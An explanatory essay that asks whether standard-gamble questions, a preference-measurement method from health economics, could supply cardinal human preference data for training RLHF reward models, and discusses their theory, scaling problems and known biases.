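# Are standard-gamble questions a valid way to collect human preference data for training reward models?

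## What is a standard gamble, and what is a reward model?

A standard gamble is a question that measures how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. The person chooses between an outcome that is certain and a lottery that may turn out better or worse, and an interviewer changes the odds of the lottery until the person finds the two equally attractive. The odds at that point give a numerical value for the certain outcome. The method grew out of decision theory in the 1940s, and health economists have long used it to assign numerical values to illness and disability.

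A reward model is a program used to train AI systems. It reads an AI system's output and gives it a numerical score. Developers train the reward model on human judgements, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score higher. To collect these judgements, they usually show a person two answers and ask which is better. Standard gambles could replace or supplement that question if the theory behind them is right about what people's answers mean.

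### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are used in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them. Third, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of answers that score well.

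The data for the middle step are prompts with two answers each, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how picks come about, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength s, a positive number, and that a judge picks answer A over answer B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

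P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An answer of strength 3 therefore beats an answer of strength 1 three times out of four. Reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, which is the score r. Putting s = e^r into the formula and dividing through gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them.

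In practice, the developer adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, or score, for each text. The model scores both answers, the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the human's choice, and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty across all the comparisons.

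A single pick of this sort is ordinal, meaning that it gives only the order of two options, like the finishing order of a race. Cardinal data, like the finishing times, also give the distance between them. Bradley–Terry scores have distances between them too, but these reflect how consistently judges choose one answer over another, which need not match how strongly they prefer it.

Some collection forms record how strongly annotators prefer one response over the other. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows a five-point form that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point form, used in early language-model work, that has no middle option for a tie. Developers who used the eight-point form still reduced the answers to "chosen" or "rejected" before training the reward model.

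Human picks still matter in 2026, but less than they did when ChatGPT appeared. Lambert divides the later training of language models into three methods: imitation of good example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Human preferences enter mainly through preference training, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. Even there, AI models now do much of the judging. Some developers use AI judges for most comparisons and people for the difficult ones, and Nvidia has mixed AI feedback with human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI. As Lambert acknowledges, nobody outside the leading companies knows the proportions in their newest models, so it is hard to say how much a better question for human raters would help.

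### One gamble, step by step

A worked example on the blog Healthcare Economist comes from Stiggelbout and de Haes's 2001 overview of cancer patients' preferences. The sure outcome, which is the one to be valued, is living out one's remaining years with artificial speech. The lottery's two possible outcomes, called anchors, are optimal health, which gets the value 1, and immediate death, which gets the value 0.

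The interviewer describes a choice between keeping the artificial voice for life and accepting a treatment that brings optimal health with probability p and immediate death with probability 1 − p. Anyone who dislikes the artificial voice would accept the treatment at p = 1, when it is certain to work, and anyone who prefers life with the voice to death would refuse it at p = 0, when it is certain to kill. The patient's answer changes somewhere in between. If the patient accepts at 0.95, refuses at 0.85, and cannot choose at 0.90, then 0.90 is the indifference probability.

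The step from that probability to a value uses expected utility, the theory that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. At the point of indifference the two options are worth the same, so

u(sure) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst) = p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p

and life with artificial speech has a utility of 0.90. Newcomers often expect the number to run the other way. A high p means that the patient wants very good odds before giving up the sure outcome, and so values it highly.

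Assigning 1 to optimal health and 0 to death is a convention, like assigning 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. The gamble measures where another health state falls between the two. In this example, the patient's answer puts life with an artificial voice at 0.9, a tenth of the way from optimal health to death.

Interviewers have several ways to find the switching point. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, a study of melanoma patients, describes the two common ones. In top-down titration, the chance of full health starts high and falls step by step. In the ping-pong method, it alternates between high and low values. A third format, the choice list, shows all the choices on one screen. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) gave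 302 members of the British public lists of eleven rows, with the risk of death falling from 100% to 0% in ten-point steps. Such a list is quick to fill in online, but it only narrows the switching point to a ten-point range, so two outcomes worth 0.93 and 0.97 may well get the same value.

Indifference can be hard to explain to people. When Oliver (2003) piloted the questions for *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, some people had trouble grasping the idea. He instead asked respondents for the smallest chance of success at which they would accept the treatment, and used their answers to approximate the point of indifference.

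### The same gamble with chatbot answers

The derivation does not require the outcomes to be health states, so they can also be a chatbot's answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and it could give any of three answers. The dangerously wrong answer names a dose that can destroy the liver. The adequate answer gives only the correct limit. The excellent answer also warns that many cold remedies contain paracetamol and explains what to do after an overdose.

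A rater now chooses between getting the adequate answer for certain and a lottery that gives the excellent answer with probability p and the dangerous one with probability 1 − p. One rater, worried about liver damage, switches to the lottery at p = 0.98. Another assumes that most people check the packet anyway, and switches at 0.60. Both rank the three answers in the same order, so pairwise comparisons would produce identical data from them, but the gambles distinguish them. If the dangerous answer is worth 0 and the excellent answer 1, the adequate answer is worth the value of p at which the rater switches. The step from dangerous to adequate is therefore p / (1 − p) times as large as the step from adequate to excellent, which is 49 times for the first rater and 1.5 times for the second.

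Medical researchers already use nearly the same kind of gamble. Wang, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, interviewed 40 women who were considering or undergoing breast reconstruction. In their example, a woman chooses between a good result for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent result and a 5% chance of a poor one. If she takes the gamble, the interviewer lowers the chance of an excellent result to 90%, raises the chance of a poor one to 10%, and continues this way until she prefers the certain result.

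### Chaining

The basic version works poorly when the sure outcome is mild or brief. Robinson and colleagues wanted a value for a seizure whose effects they described as lasting one day. Weighing one bad day against a risk of immediate death is an odd comparison, and they expected it to give biased answers. They therefore used a chained gamble, in which an intermediate outcome replaces death as the lower anchor.

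It has two steps. The respondent first values the intermediate outcome, in this case a severe health state that is still better than death, with an ordinary gamble between perfect health and death. Call its value H. Then comes the seizure: a day with the seizure for certain, or a lottery between a day of perfect health (probability p) and a day in the severe state (probability 1 − p). Expected utility gives

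u(seizure) = p·1 + (1 − p)·H

If a respondent has H = 0.30 and switches at p = 0.50 in the second step, the value of the seizure is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.65. Wang and colleagues used the same formula, with each woman's least preferred surgical result as the intermediate outcome and death as the worst outcome.

Chaining would probably be unavoidable with chatbots, since most pairs of answers that raters see differ by far less than a dangerous error. The cautious rater values the adequate answer at 0.98, so a good answer, which lies between adequate and excellent, must be worth between 0.98 and 1. A direct gamble against the dangerous answer would have to separate values within that narrow range. In a chained gamble, the rater instead weighs the good answer against a lottery between excellent and adequate. If the rater switches when the probability p of the excellent answer is 0.60, the good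 answer is worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.992. However, any error in valuing the adequate answer carries over, multiplied by 1 − p (here 0.40), into every value calculated from it.

Each route can also be used to check the other. Oliver shows that if a person values one outcome at p and a worse one at q in direct gambles, a chained gamble between the best outcome and the worse one should give a switching point of (p − q) / (1 − q). For the chatbot figures, that is (0.992 − 0.98) / 0.02, or 0.60 again. Real respondents' answers often differ from this prediction, which is part of the evidence on bias.

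### From decision theory to health economics

In the early twentieth century, many economists doubted that utility was a quantity. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, these "ordinalists" wanted to give up numerical utility, but expected utility is an average of those numbers and can't be calculated without them. Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, when he saw that a person's choices under uncertainty reveal more than how they rank the outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

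Their theorem starts from four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries. The person can compare any two lotteries, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. For any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, there is some probability of the better outcome at which a lottery between those two is exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged (independence). Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the probability-weighted average of some set of utility numbers, and only the zero and the unit of those numbers are arbitrary. Continuity guarantees that a switching point exists. Independence permits chaining because it lets an intermediate outcome replace a lottery of equal value.

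Health economists wanted such numbers to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. They multiply years by utility to get quality-adjusted life years, so ten years at 0.90 count as nine. By 1994, when Gafni published *The standard gamble method*, the gamble was the recommended way to measure preferences under uncertainty for clinical decisions and the evaluation of health programmes. But Gafni warned that users misread its results, often by ignoring how long a health state lasts.

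The standard gamble was a criterion method, meaning that other methods were judged against it. Oliver traces the phrase "gold standard" to papers by Torrance in 1986 and by Torrance and Feeny in 1989. The argument was that medical decisions carry risk, and that the gamble follows from the axioms of expected utility while its main rivals do not. One rival is the time trade-off, which involves no lottery. A man with 15 years to live says how many years in optimal health would be as good as all 15 with artificial speech, and an answer of 12 gives 12/15, or 0.80. Another is the visual analogue scale, a line on which he marks how good the state is. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a glossary entry last updated in October 2025, still describes the gamble as often regarded as the most appropriate method, at least where decisions involve risk. That reputation rests on expected utility theory, which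 describes people who satisfy the axioms and have understood the choice they face.

### How an answer can go wrong

Validity is whether an answer measures what researchers take it to measure, which here is the strength of a person's preference. A mathematics test in a language the pupil barely reads has poor validity because the mark mostly reflects reading ability. Reliability is whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again. For example, a patient who switches at 0.90 in both March and April is giving reliable answers. An answer can be reliable without being valid, since a person can misunderstand the question the same way each time. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially probabilities. A numerate person can easily tell that a 1 in 10 risk is larger than a 1 in 100 risk.

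Suppose a patient's true value for artificial speech is 0.90. Random error scatters the patient's answers around that value, perhaps 0.86 one day and 0.93 another, but the average of many answers is close to 0.90. Systematic bias shifts answers in the same direction every time. If people dislike gambling with their lives for reasons that expected utility leaves out, those whose true value is 0.90 may all answer 0.95, and a larger sample only makes the wrong figure more precise. A researcher who knows the size of the bias can still subtract it.

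The remaining failure is answering a different question from the one asked. A rater in the paracetamol example might mistake p for a score, decide that the adequate answer deserves seven out of ten, and enter 70%. This mistake is hard to spot because the entry is within the permitted range and may even rise and fall with the quality of the answers. But the rater never weighed the chance of an excellent answer against the risk of a dangerous one, so neither averaging nor a standard correction will recover their indifference probability. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", and so very dependable after careful filtering. This rule describes data in which people mostly pick the better of two answers, a question that is hard to misread. It would apply to gambles only if raters understood them about as well.

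## Why would anyone train a reward model on gambles?

A developer who trains a chatbot has to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others, but a list of winning answers doesn't show how much each win matters. Suppose the developer can release one of two versions. Version A gives an adequate answer about paracetamol but writes clumsy birthday messages. Version B writes charming birthday messages but names a dose of paracetamol that can destroy the liver. A rater who compares their answers prompt by prompt records one win for each version, although the win on paracetamol matters far more. The argument for gambles is that they could measure this difference in importance.

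### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can make up for this gap in the data. They represent a language model as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. They assume that the developer's preferences over whole models meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A training algorithm takes in comparisons between answers to the same prompt and a set of models the developer could feasibly build, then picks one of those models. Whitfill and Slocum show that no such algorithm picks the developer's favourite for every possible set of preferences and every feasible set of models, however many comparisons it receives.

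The proof needs only two models, versions A and B, and two prompts. Suppose one developer runs a health helpline and prefers A, while another sells greetings cards, cares mostly about charm, and prefers B. Both agree that the safe dose is the better answer to the first prompt and that the charming message is the better answer to the second, so they supply identical comparisons. Given the same data and the same candidates, an algorithm returns the same model to both developers, and it is the wrong one for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because both developers would answer them all the same way.

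An algorithm could fail the standard of "every possible set of preferences" and still choose well most of the time, and the problem disappears if one model is better on every prompt. So it matters how often training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples finished with a higher loss than they started with. This is modest evidence of trade-offs, since some of those losses may have risen because of noise and not because an improvement elsewhere required it.

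Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, covers the harder case of many annotators with different tastes, where the results are less bleak. Researchers studying this case measure "distortion", the ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare that the learned policy delivers. If each annotator contributes one comparison, every learning rule has a distortion of at least roughly η/2 for some set of preferences, where η measures how reliably annotators pick the answer they like better. If η is 10, the learned policy delivers at most about a fifth of the possible welfare for those preferences. But one known method never does worse than this bound, so comparisons alone can still guarantee a fraction of the possible welfare.

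### Reading strength from inconsistency

The theorem assumes perfectly consistent raters. Real raters sometimes pick the worse answer, and Bradley–Terry training uses how often they do to estimate the distance between scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function when the data is unlimited. Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors also reveal the size of the differences, so raters who make such errors are more informative than perfect ones. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a way to learn preference strength from response times, similarly defends ordinary training on the grounds that it often learns preference strength implicitly.

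The result of Skalse and colleagues depends heavily on raters making exactly the kind of errors the model assumes, and Whitfill and Slocum doubt that error rates track importance at all. They compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake in an answer with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly every rater prefers the improved version in both cases. If 99% do, Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements the same value, ln(99), or about 4.6 points. If the medical improvement were worth ten times as much, 46 points, the model would predict one wrong pick in about 10²⁰ comparisons. No dataset is large enough to show an error rate that low, and lapses of attention would keep the actual rate well above it anyway.

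Their other objections are weaker. Most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so the data can't show how often raters prefer one answer to the other, but a reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs. They also report that the amounts raters said they would pay for better answers don't follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution that they think Bradley–Terry implies. But Bradley–Terry's assumption is about errors on a given pair and leaves open how values vary across pairs.

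### What lotteries would add

Gambles measure how much more a rater prefers one outcome to another without relying on the rater's mistakes, so a perfectly consistent rater is as useful as an erratic one. Skalse and colleagues show that a person's preferences over gambles determine the reward function, except for its unit and some changes that don't affect those preferences. The method assumes that raters follow expected utility theory, so a developer who switches from comparisons to gambles replaces an assumption about how people err with one about how they treat risk.

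There is another reason to want utilities in particular. Developers don't know which prompts users will send, so choosing a model is already a choice under uncertainty. Whitfill and Slocum use this to borrow a result from decision theory, with prompts in the role of unknown states of the world and a model in the role of a plan for every state. The four conditions then imply that the developer values a model π at

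V(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) · r(x, y)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. RLHF also maximises an average reward of this form. For the average to make sense, a gain of 5 points on one prompt has to be exactly as good as gains of 1 point on five others. Win rates have no such property except by luck. Indifference probabilities have it if expected utility theory holds and if the answers to different prompts are on the same scale.

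The second condition is easy to overlook. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions represent the same preferences over models only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

with a positive. The shift b(x) may differ from prompt to prompt. Adding ten points to every possible answer about paracetamol changes nothing, since every model has to answer that question. But the scale factor a must be the same for all prompts, because doubling the scores on a single prompt doubles its importance relative to the rest.

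### The anchor problem

The obvious way to run gambles on chatbot answers, using each prompt's best and worst answers as its anchors, breaks this rule. On a common scale, the best answer about paracetamol might be 100 points better than the worst, while the best birthday message might be only 2 points better.

| Answer | Value on a common scale | Value from the prompt's own anchors |
|---|---|---|
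| Paracetamol: dangerous | 0 | 0 |
| Paracetamol: adequate | 98 | 0.98 |
| Paracetamol: excellent | 100 | 1 |
| Birthday message: clumsy | 0 | 0 |
| Birthday message: decent | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Birthday message: charming | 2 | 1 |

Version A, with its adequate medical answer and clumsy message, is worth 98 + 0 = 98 on the common scale, and version B is worth 0 + 2 = 2. With separate anchors, A scores 0.98 + 0 = 0.98 and B scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the developer releases B, the chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose. This happens even though everyone understood the questions and answered accurately, because the gambles divided the medical values by 100 and the birthday values by only 2, which gave birthday messages 50 times too much weight relative to medical answers.

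Ordinary comparisons might well have done better. If 99% of raters prefer the adequate medical answer to the dangerous one and 90% prefer the charming message to the clumsy one, Bradley–Terry puts the first gap at 4.6 points and the second at 2.2. That badly understates how much more the medical choice matters, but it still favours version A. Bradley–Terry assumes that raters are equally noisy on every prompt, which gives it a common scale of sorts that a set of gambles with separate anchors lacks.

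Restoring a common scale means asking people to gamble across unrelated answers. Picture a user who sends both prompts. The best outcome is an excellent medical answer and a charming message, the worst is a dangerous answer and a clumsy message, and the difference between them is 102 points. The rater now chooses between two options:

- the dangerous medical answer and the charming message for certain
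- a lottery that gives the best answers to both prompts with probability p, and the worst answers to both with probability 1 − p

The sure option is worth 2/102, so an ideal rater switches at p ≈ 0.02. In effect, the rater is deciding whether to give up a charming birthday message for a 2% chance of avoiding liver damage. This is a strange question, and a rater who makes the small error of answering 0.05 gives every birthday message about two and a half times its correct value.

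Decision analysts faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, when they tried to value products with many features. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) rely mostly on "local" gambles, which vary a few features and hold the others fixed. Each local gamble yields values on its own scale from 0 to 1. They write that questions about complete products are "unavoidable" if these values are to be put on a common scale. Their *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) keeps such questions to a minimum. In the simplest case, where a person's value for a product is the sum of the values of its features, one question per feature is enough if the worst product serves as the reference point.

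If prompts took the place of features, a rater could value the answers to each prompt locally and then calibrate each prompt against a single reference prompt, such as the one about paracetamol. No question would involve more than two prompts, well below the five or six features that people can meaningfully compare, according to Braziunas and Boutilier. But a dataset of 50,000 prompts would need about 50,000 calibrating gambles, unless the developer grouped similar prompts and gave each group one scale.

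The developer could instead set the weights. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns the developer's own preferences, and a developer can decide that a dangerous medical error matters 50 times as much as a clumsy birthday message. Local gambles would then supply the values within each prompt. This seems more practical than asking thousands of raters to weigh medical errors against birthday messages, but it also removes much of the original reason for using gambles, since the developer's judgement would now provide the information that comparisons lacked.

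### Gambles in earlier AI research

The proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also shows how to construct a utility function. You list every outcome, sort the list from worst to best, and find the probability at which a person is indifferent between each outcome and a lottery over the two extremes. For 1,000 outcomes, sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. Asking four yes-or-no gambles for each outcome adds about 4,000 questions and only narrows each value to a band about six percentage points wide. A chatbot's possible answers are too numerous to list. The practical alternative is to treat each human judgement as a true value plus random noise, and to estimate the values from ordinary comparisons. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the resulting formula is nearly the same as Bradley–Terry. In this sense, a standard reward model is a more practical substitute for the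 theorem's utility function, one that uses rater error instead of risk to measure how far apart outcomes are.

Some researchers have looked for ways to ask fewer gamble questions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that moves between states by taking actions and earns a reward for each state and action. Their system learns the rewards by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Is this reward at least b?" They point out that a standard gamble can replace this direct question about a number. If the best reward is 1 and the worst is 0, "Is it at least 0.7?" becomes "Would you rather have this for certain than a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst?" Each question is a single step of a standard gamble, so the person never has to name a point of indifference, a concept some of Oliver's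 pilot respondents found hard to grasp.

At each stage, the system also uses the available information about the rewards to find the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, then selects a question about a reward that could change that loss. On small random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources to servers, the worst-case loss fell almost to zero after questions about only 12% of the 900 rewards. A developer may therefore need far fewer gambles than the textbook recipe suggests. But these experiments don't show whether people can answer the questions, because a computer program generated error-free answers from known rewards.

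*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) infers preferences from people's decisions instead of their answers to questions. In its running example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treating is therefore the best choice whenever q is at least c. An observer who knows q for each patient can estimate c from the value of q at which the doctor starts treating, much as an interviewer looks for the switching point in a standard gamble.

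Laidlaw and Russell prove that this works only if some of the decisions are uncertain. If the patients' probabilities of being sick are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every diagnosis is certain, the doctor treats all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones whatever the value of c, so c can't be inferred from any number of decisions. Similarly, if raters compare a safe dose with a dangerous one, they all pick the safe dose, and we can't tell from that choice how much each rater cares about safety.

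This is probably the best theoretical argument for putting risk into the questions. However, Laidlaw and Russell note that people may choose differently when they are told the odds than when they learn them from experience, which is a reason to prefer observing real decisions to asking about hypothetical gambles. But to learn from real decisions, the observer has to know the probabilities that the decision-maker faced. Their method can handle some imperfect decisions, such as those of a doctor who ignores part of a patient's record. Like the standard gamble, however, it assumes that people maximise expected utility, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge may not be true.

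### No reward model to test

As of December 2026, no published language-model reward model appears to have been trained on people's answers to standard gambles. Whitfill and Slocum, who make the most direct case for cardinal data, collected willingness-to-pay answers and mention lottery choices only as an idea for future work. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) comes close. Its method estimates utilities from choices between lotteries and allows for mistakes, but its experiments use a simulated decision-maker. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates language models' own utilities from forced choices between two outcomes.

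Developers who want to use preference strength mostly rely on graded labels such as "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists several ways to train on these labels. Some developers require a larger score gap for stronger preferences, some give strong preferences more weight in the training loss, and others convert each label into a probability. The paper's own method treats the labels as ordered categories and predicts the right one, or one next to it, about 85% of the time. Graded labels are quick to collect and don't require raters to consider probabilities, but they don't remove the problem of scale, because a rater may call both a safer dose and a funnier birthday message "much better".

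There is no reward model trained on gambles to examine, so the evidence on whether gambles are valid has to come from other fields, mainly health economics. The match is imperfect because patients usually answer a few questions about their own health, often with death as the worst outcome, whereas paid raters would answer hundreds of questions about text written for strangers. Findings about whether people understand the question probably transfer fairly well, because its form is the same whatever the outcomes are. Findings about how far answers depart from expected utility are less certain to transfer, because people's attitudes to risk may change when the stakes are a chatbot's answer rather than their own lives.

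## Does an answer measure strength of preference if the question is understood?

Even if a rater understands the gamble and reports the exact point of indifference, the indifference probability p equals the utility of the sure outcome only if two further assumptions hold. First, the rater must take probabilities at face value, so that a 90% chance of something counts nine times as much as a 10% chance. Second, each outcome must keep the same value whatever other outcomes the question mentions. People in experiments often violate both assumptions. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, attributes this to probability weighting (treating stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are) and loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain).

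### Probability weighting

A common formula for the weight that a person gives to a stated probability p is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If δ and γ are both 1, the weight is p. If γ is below 1, people are too sensitive to changes in p near 0 and 1 and not sensitive enough to changes in between. Changing δ raises or lowers the whole curve. The median participant in a 1999 study by Richard Gonzalez and George Wu had δ = 0.77 and γ = 0.44. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues use these values to check their results in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025).

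The arithmetic is easier with odds, because the formula is equivalent to

w / (1 − w) = δ × (p / (1 − p))^γ

A person who is indifferent at p = 0.90 values the sure outcome at about 0.67. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. Raising 9 to the power 0.44 gives 2.63, and multiplying by 0.77 gives 2.02. Odds of 2.02 to 1 correspond to a weight of 0.67, so with anchors worth 1 and 0, the lottery is worth 0.67. A person who values the sure outcome at 0.90 would be indifferent only if the chance of the best outcome were 99.6%.

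With these figures, people overweight probabilities below about 0.39 and underweight those above it. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, puts the crossover at about 0.35 and notes that most standard-gamble answers are well above it. Probability weighting therefore usually makes the measured value too high.

The spacing between outcomes changes even more than the values do. The cautious rater in the paracetamol example switched at 0.98, which made the step from dangerous to adequate 49 times as large as the step from adequate to excellent. If that rater weights probabilities like Gonzalez and Wu's median participant, the adequate answer is worth 0.81 and the ratio falls to 4.3. With the same weighting, the ratio for the rater who switched at 0.60 falls from 1.5 to 0.9. The cautious rater still has the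 larger ratio, but a reward model trained on the corrected values would learn a much milder penalty for dangerous answers.

### Loss aversion

An outcome counts as a loss only by comparison with something else. In a standard gamble, the obvious comparison is the sure outcome, because it stays fixed while the odds change. If the sure outcome has utility u, the lottery offers a gain of 1 − u with probability p and a loss of u with probability 1 − p. A person who multiplies losses by λ is indifferent when

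p × (1 − u) = λ × (1 − p) × u

Solving for p gives

p = λu / (λu + 1 − u)

With λ = 1, p equals u, as expected utility requires. With λ = 2, which counts losses double, a true utility of 0.50 produces an answer of 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, and a true utility of 0.80 produces 1.6 / 1.8, or 0.89. A researcher can recover the utility from an answer by solving the same equation for u, which gives u = p / (p + λ(1 − p)).

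Someone with both habits also weights the probability of the loss, so the balance becomes w(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w(1 − p) × u. The table gives the utility implied by several stated answers, using Gonzalez and Wu's median figures for weighting and λ = 2 for loss aversion.

| Stated answer | Weighting only | Loss aversion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
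| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

At high probabilities the biases add up, so a stated 0.90 may come from a utility of 0.60. At low probabilities they act in opposite directions, and at 0.20 they cancel. A developer therefore can't correct the answers by subtracting the same number from each.

### Answers that contradict each other

Researchers can't observe a person's true utility directly, so they check whether the person's answers are consistent. Expected utility implies that changing the anchors should change p but not the calculated value of the sure outcome. Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues (1982) tested this in *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine*. They asked 64 patients to value a set of health states, first with perfect health and death as anchors and then with other health states. Changing the anchors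 significantly altered the values, which the researchers concluded was a major limitation on using the method in medicine.

People might answer inconsistently because health states are hard to imagine. Oliver removed that difficulty by asking only about years of life in full health. His 30 respondents, all students or graduates, valued 10, 20 and 30 years against a lottery between 40 years and immediate death. They then answered seven more gambles in which other lengths of life replaced one or both of the lottery's outcomes. Replacing only the better outcome made no significant difference in three comparisons. When he replaced the worse outcome, the calculated values differed significantly in three comparisons out of four, and the chained values, which combine answers to different gambles, tended to be higher.

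Loss aversion would produce an error in this direction. Suppose a respondent weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and has true values of 0.50 for 10 years and 0.80 for 20 years. Direct gambles give 0.67 and 0.89. In a chained gamble, the respondent compares 20 years for certain with a lottery between 40 years and 10 years. Without loss aversion, the respondent would switch to the lottery at a 0.60 chance of 40 years. Loss aversion raises that to 0.75, and the chaining formula then gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.92. The two methods therefore give different values for the same 20 years, 0.89 and 0.92, and both are above the true value of 0.80.

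*Lottery Equivalents*, a note on utility assessment, lists chaining among the main drawbacks of the conventional methods because it can magnify a bias. This is a problem for gambles on chatbot answers, which would probably need chaining.

*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) compares the standard gamble, in which the sure outcome is fixed and the person states the odds, with the certainty-equivalence method, in which the odds are fixed and the person states the sure outcome. Someone who says that a 50% chance of $200 is worth $80 for certain should later say that $80 for certain is worth a 50% chance of $200. If they don't, probability weighting can't explain the inconsistency, because the person gives 50% the same weight in both questions.

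Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, with gains and losses and with the questions in both orders, and found serious inconsistencies in every one. They showed that random error could produce some bias, but not the pattern they saw. None of five psychological explanations, including anchoring and regret, could account for the pattern alone. They favor the explanation that people's reference point shifts. When the question fixes the sure amount at $80, people start to treat the $80 as theirs, so they see winning nothing as a loss of $80. They then demand better odds than they would for a lottery that offers only gains.

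These experiments are good evidence that answers depend on the form of the question even when people understand it. Oliver's respondents were well educated, had worked through a practice question and could revise their answers. The experiments don't prove that loss aversion is the cause. The economist Ryan Oprea, for instance, attributes such patterns to the complexity of valuing lotteries.

### Why gambles give higher values than time trade-offs

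If standard gambles overstate utilities, a method without risk should give lower ones, and the time trade-off usually does. Lipman and Pachur, in *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, asked 167 people in the United Kingdom to value four conditions by both methods. The gambles gave a higher average for every condition: 0.72 against 0.68 for using a wheelchair, 0.66 against 0.61 for arthritis, 0.56 against 0.51 for depression, and 0.80 against 0.78 for diabetes.

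Health economists traditionally attributed the gap to the time trade-off, which treats every year of life as equally valuable, whereas most people value the near future more. Giving up distant years therefore matters less to them than the calculation assumes, and the health state looks worse than it is. Bleichrodt argues that this can't fully explain the gap. The standard gamble makes no such assumption about years, so if people followed expected utility, its values would match their preferences at least as well as time trade-off values do. Yet several studies had found that time trade-offs matched better.

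His explanation combines the biases described above with scale compatibility, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever the answer is measured in. People answer a time trade-off in years, so they give years too much weight and report too high a value. Loss aversion also raises the value, because they are giving up years they already have. These upward biases may roughly offset the downward bias from unequal years. In the standard gamble, probability weighting and loss aversion usually both raise the value, while scale compatibility could raise or lower it, depending on which probability the person focuses on.

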